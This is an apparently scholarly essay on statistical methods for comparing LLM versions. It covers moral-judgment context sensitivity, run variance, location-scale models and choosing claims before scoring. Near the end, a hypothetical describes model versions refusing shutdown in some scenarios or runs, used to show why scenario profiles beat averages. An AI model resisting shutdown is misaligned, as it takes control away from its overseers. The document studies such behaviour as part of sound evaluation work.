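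In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied responsiveness by giving 22 models dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, then changing a morally relevant detail, for example by replacing anonymous hostages with "your family". They averaged each result over three question forms, two answer orders and ten repetitions. Most of the changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

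The size of the shift did not depend on how often a model broke the rule in the original dilemmas, so the two look like separate traits. Releases differed in both. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more. An evaluator who compared only the original dilemmas would have missed these changes in the size of the shift.

Sauter and Schirmer varied the form of the question but kept the text of each altered dilemma the same. They acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant edits. Some of the shift in any one dilemma could therefore be a reaction to the particular words they added. This matters less for averages over more than a hundred dilemmas than it would for a profile of individual dilemmas.

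### When the spread itself changes

Two versions can have the same mean and profile but differ in how much their replies vary from run to run. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) proposes defining a model's personality as a distribution over repeated runs, including the variance. Fleeson's distribution also includes variation between situations.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a cheese, eight times per category. DeepSeek V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 categories, while its descendant V3.2 did so in only 7. The requested temperature was the same for both, and an earlier test with both models on the same host found the same contrast. At temperature zero, the difference in how unusual the two models' answers were shrank by about two thirds, so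 the update had mostly widened the range of answers the model samples.

A model can differ from other models without varying across its own runs. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while the most common answer among models was cheddar.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) found that fine-tuned models were generally less variable than their base models, by an amount that depended on the task, but DeepSeek V3.2 became more variable. The cause of such a change is hard to establish for many closed models, because 47 of the 105 services in Parikh's study ignored a request for temperature zero. Any difference then reflects the provider's settings as well as the model.

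Ordinary mixed-effects models assume that run noise has the same variance in both versions. Suppose the run variance is 36 for version A and 64 for version B. The usual analysis reports 50 and hides the difference. A mixed-effects location-scale model adds a second equation for the standard deviation of the noise:

log(standard deviation of run noise) = a + b × (1 for version B, 0 for version A)

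Here a is log(6), or 1.79, and b is log(8/6), or 0.29, so version B's replies vary 1.33 times as much as A's. In the R package brms, the analyst adds `sigma ~ version` to the formula for the scores. The second equation can also include a random effect for prompts, since some prompts produce more varied replies than others.

Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025), in *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, simulated medical data to test how errors affect a model with one equation for the mean and another for the spread. Ignoring unequal spread made the intervals for effects on the mean too narrow. An error in the mean equation biased the estimates of spread, but an error in the spread equation did not bias the estimated effects on the mean.

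Bias in the spread estimates is the greater danger when comparing versions. Suppose both versions in the opening example have run noise with a standard deviation of 7. If the analyst leaves the type of user out of the equation for the mean, version A appears to have a standard deviation of about 21 and version B of 7. The analyst would call A erratic when its responses actually depend on the type of user. Ignoring unequal spread does less harm to the comparison of version means, because in a balanced grid the average of the two variances gives the right standard error for the gap.

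Detecting a change in spread takes many repeated runs. In the 400-reply grid, each version has 100 cells with two runs, and one version's run variance must be about 1.5 times the other's for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The variances of 64 and 36 above meet that threshold. With only three runs of a whole benchmark, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5's result later fell by more than the spread of three earlier runs, and the study could not establish whether the model had changed or had always varied that much.

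### Matching the treatment to the claim

Those who treat dependence on context as error and those who treat it as part of a model's character can accept the same variance components. They disagree about the purpose of a claim, and each treatment is right for some claims.

| Claim | Version × scenario | Version × system message | Version × wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is colder than A overall | Error | Error | Error |
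| B is colder to distressed users but warmer to programmers | Signal | Error | Error |
| B is colder than A in the bank's product | Error | Signal | Error |

For an overall claim, the interactions have to stay in the error, even if they are stable. But if the version × scenario component is much larger than the version component, the average will describe few of the scenarios well, and the evaluator should also report the profile across scenarios.

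For acceptance of oversight, a profile of rates by scenario is better than a single average. Suppose one version always accepts shutdown in nine scenarios out of ten and always refuses in the tenth, while another refuses at random in 10% of runs in every scenario. Both accept shutdown 90% of the time. A developer could look for the cause of the first version's refusals and perhaps fix it, but would need a different remedy for the second.

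The bank needs results measured under its own system message, and results from another product can't replace them. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the same personality description and found that the traits readers would perceive changed with the assigned role and style of expression. The bank's customers still ask varied questions, so the version × scenario interaction remains error unless the bank wants a separate result for each kind of question.

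The version × wording interaction counts as error in all three rows because the wordings are interchangeable by design. An evaluator who cares how a version responds to terse users would need to make terseness a separate scenario.

The evaluator has to choose the claim before seeing the scores. Otherwise, an evaluator who finds no overall gap can search the scenarios for a pattern and call it the version's character. With 20 scenarios and no real differences, about one would show a significant gap by chance at the 5% level. A pattern found this way therefore needs testing on new wordings and new scenarios of the same kind.
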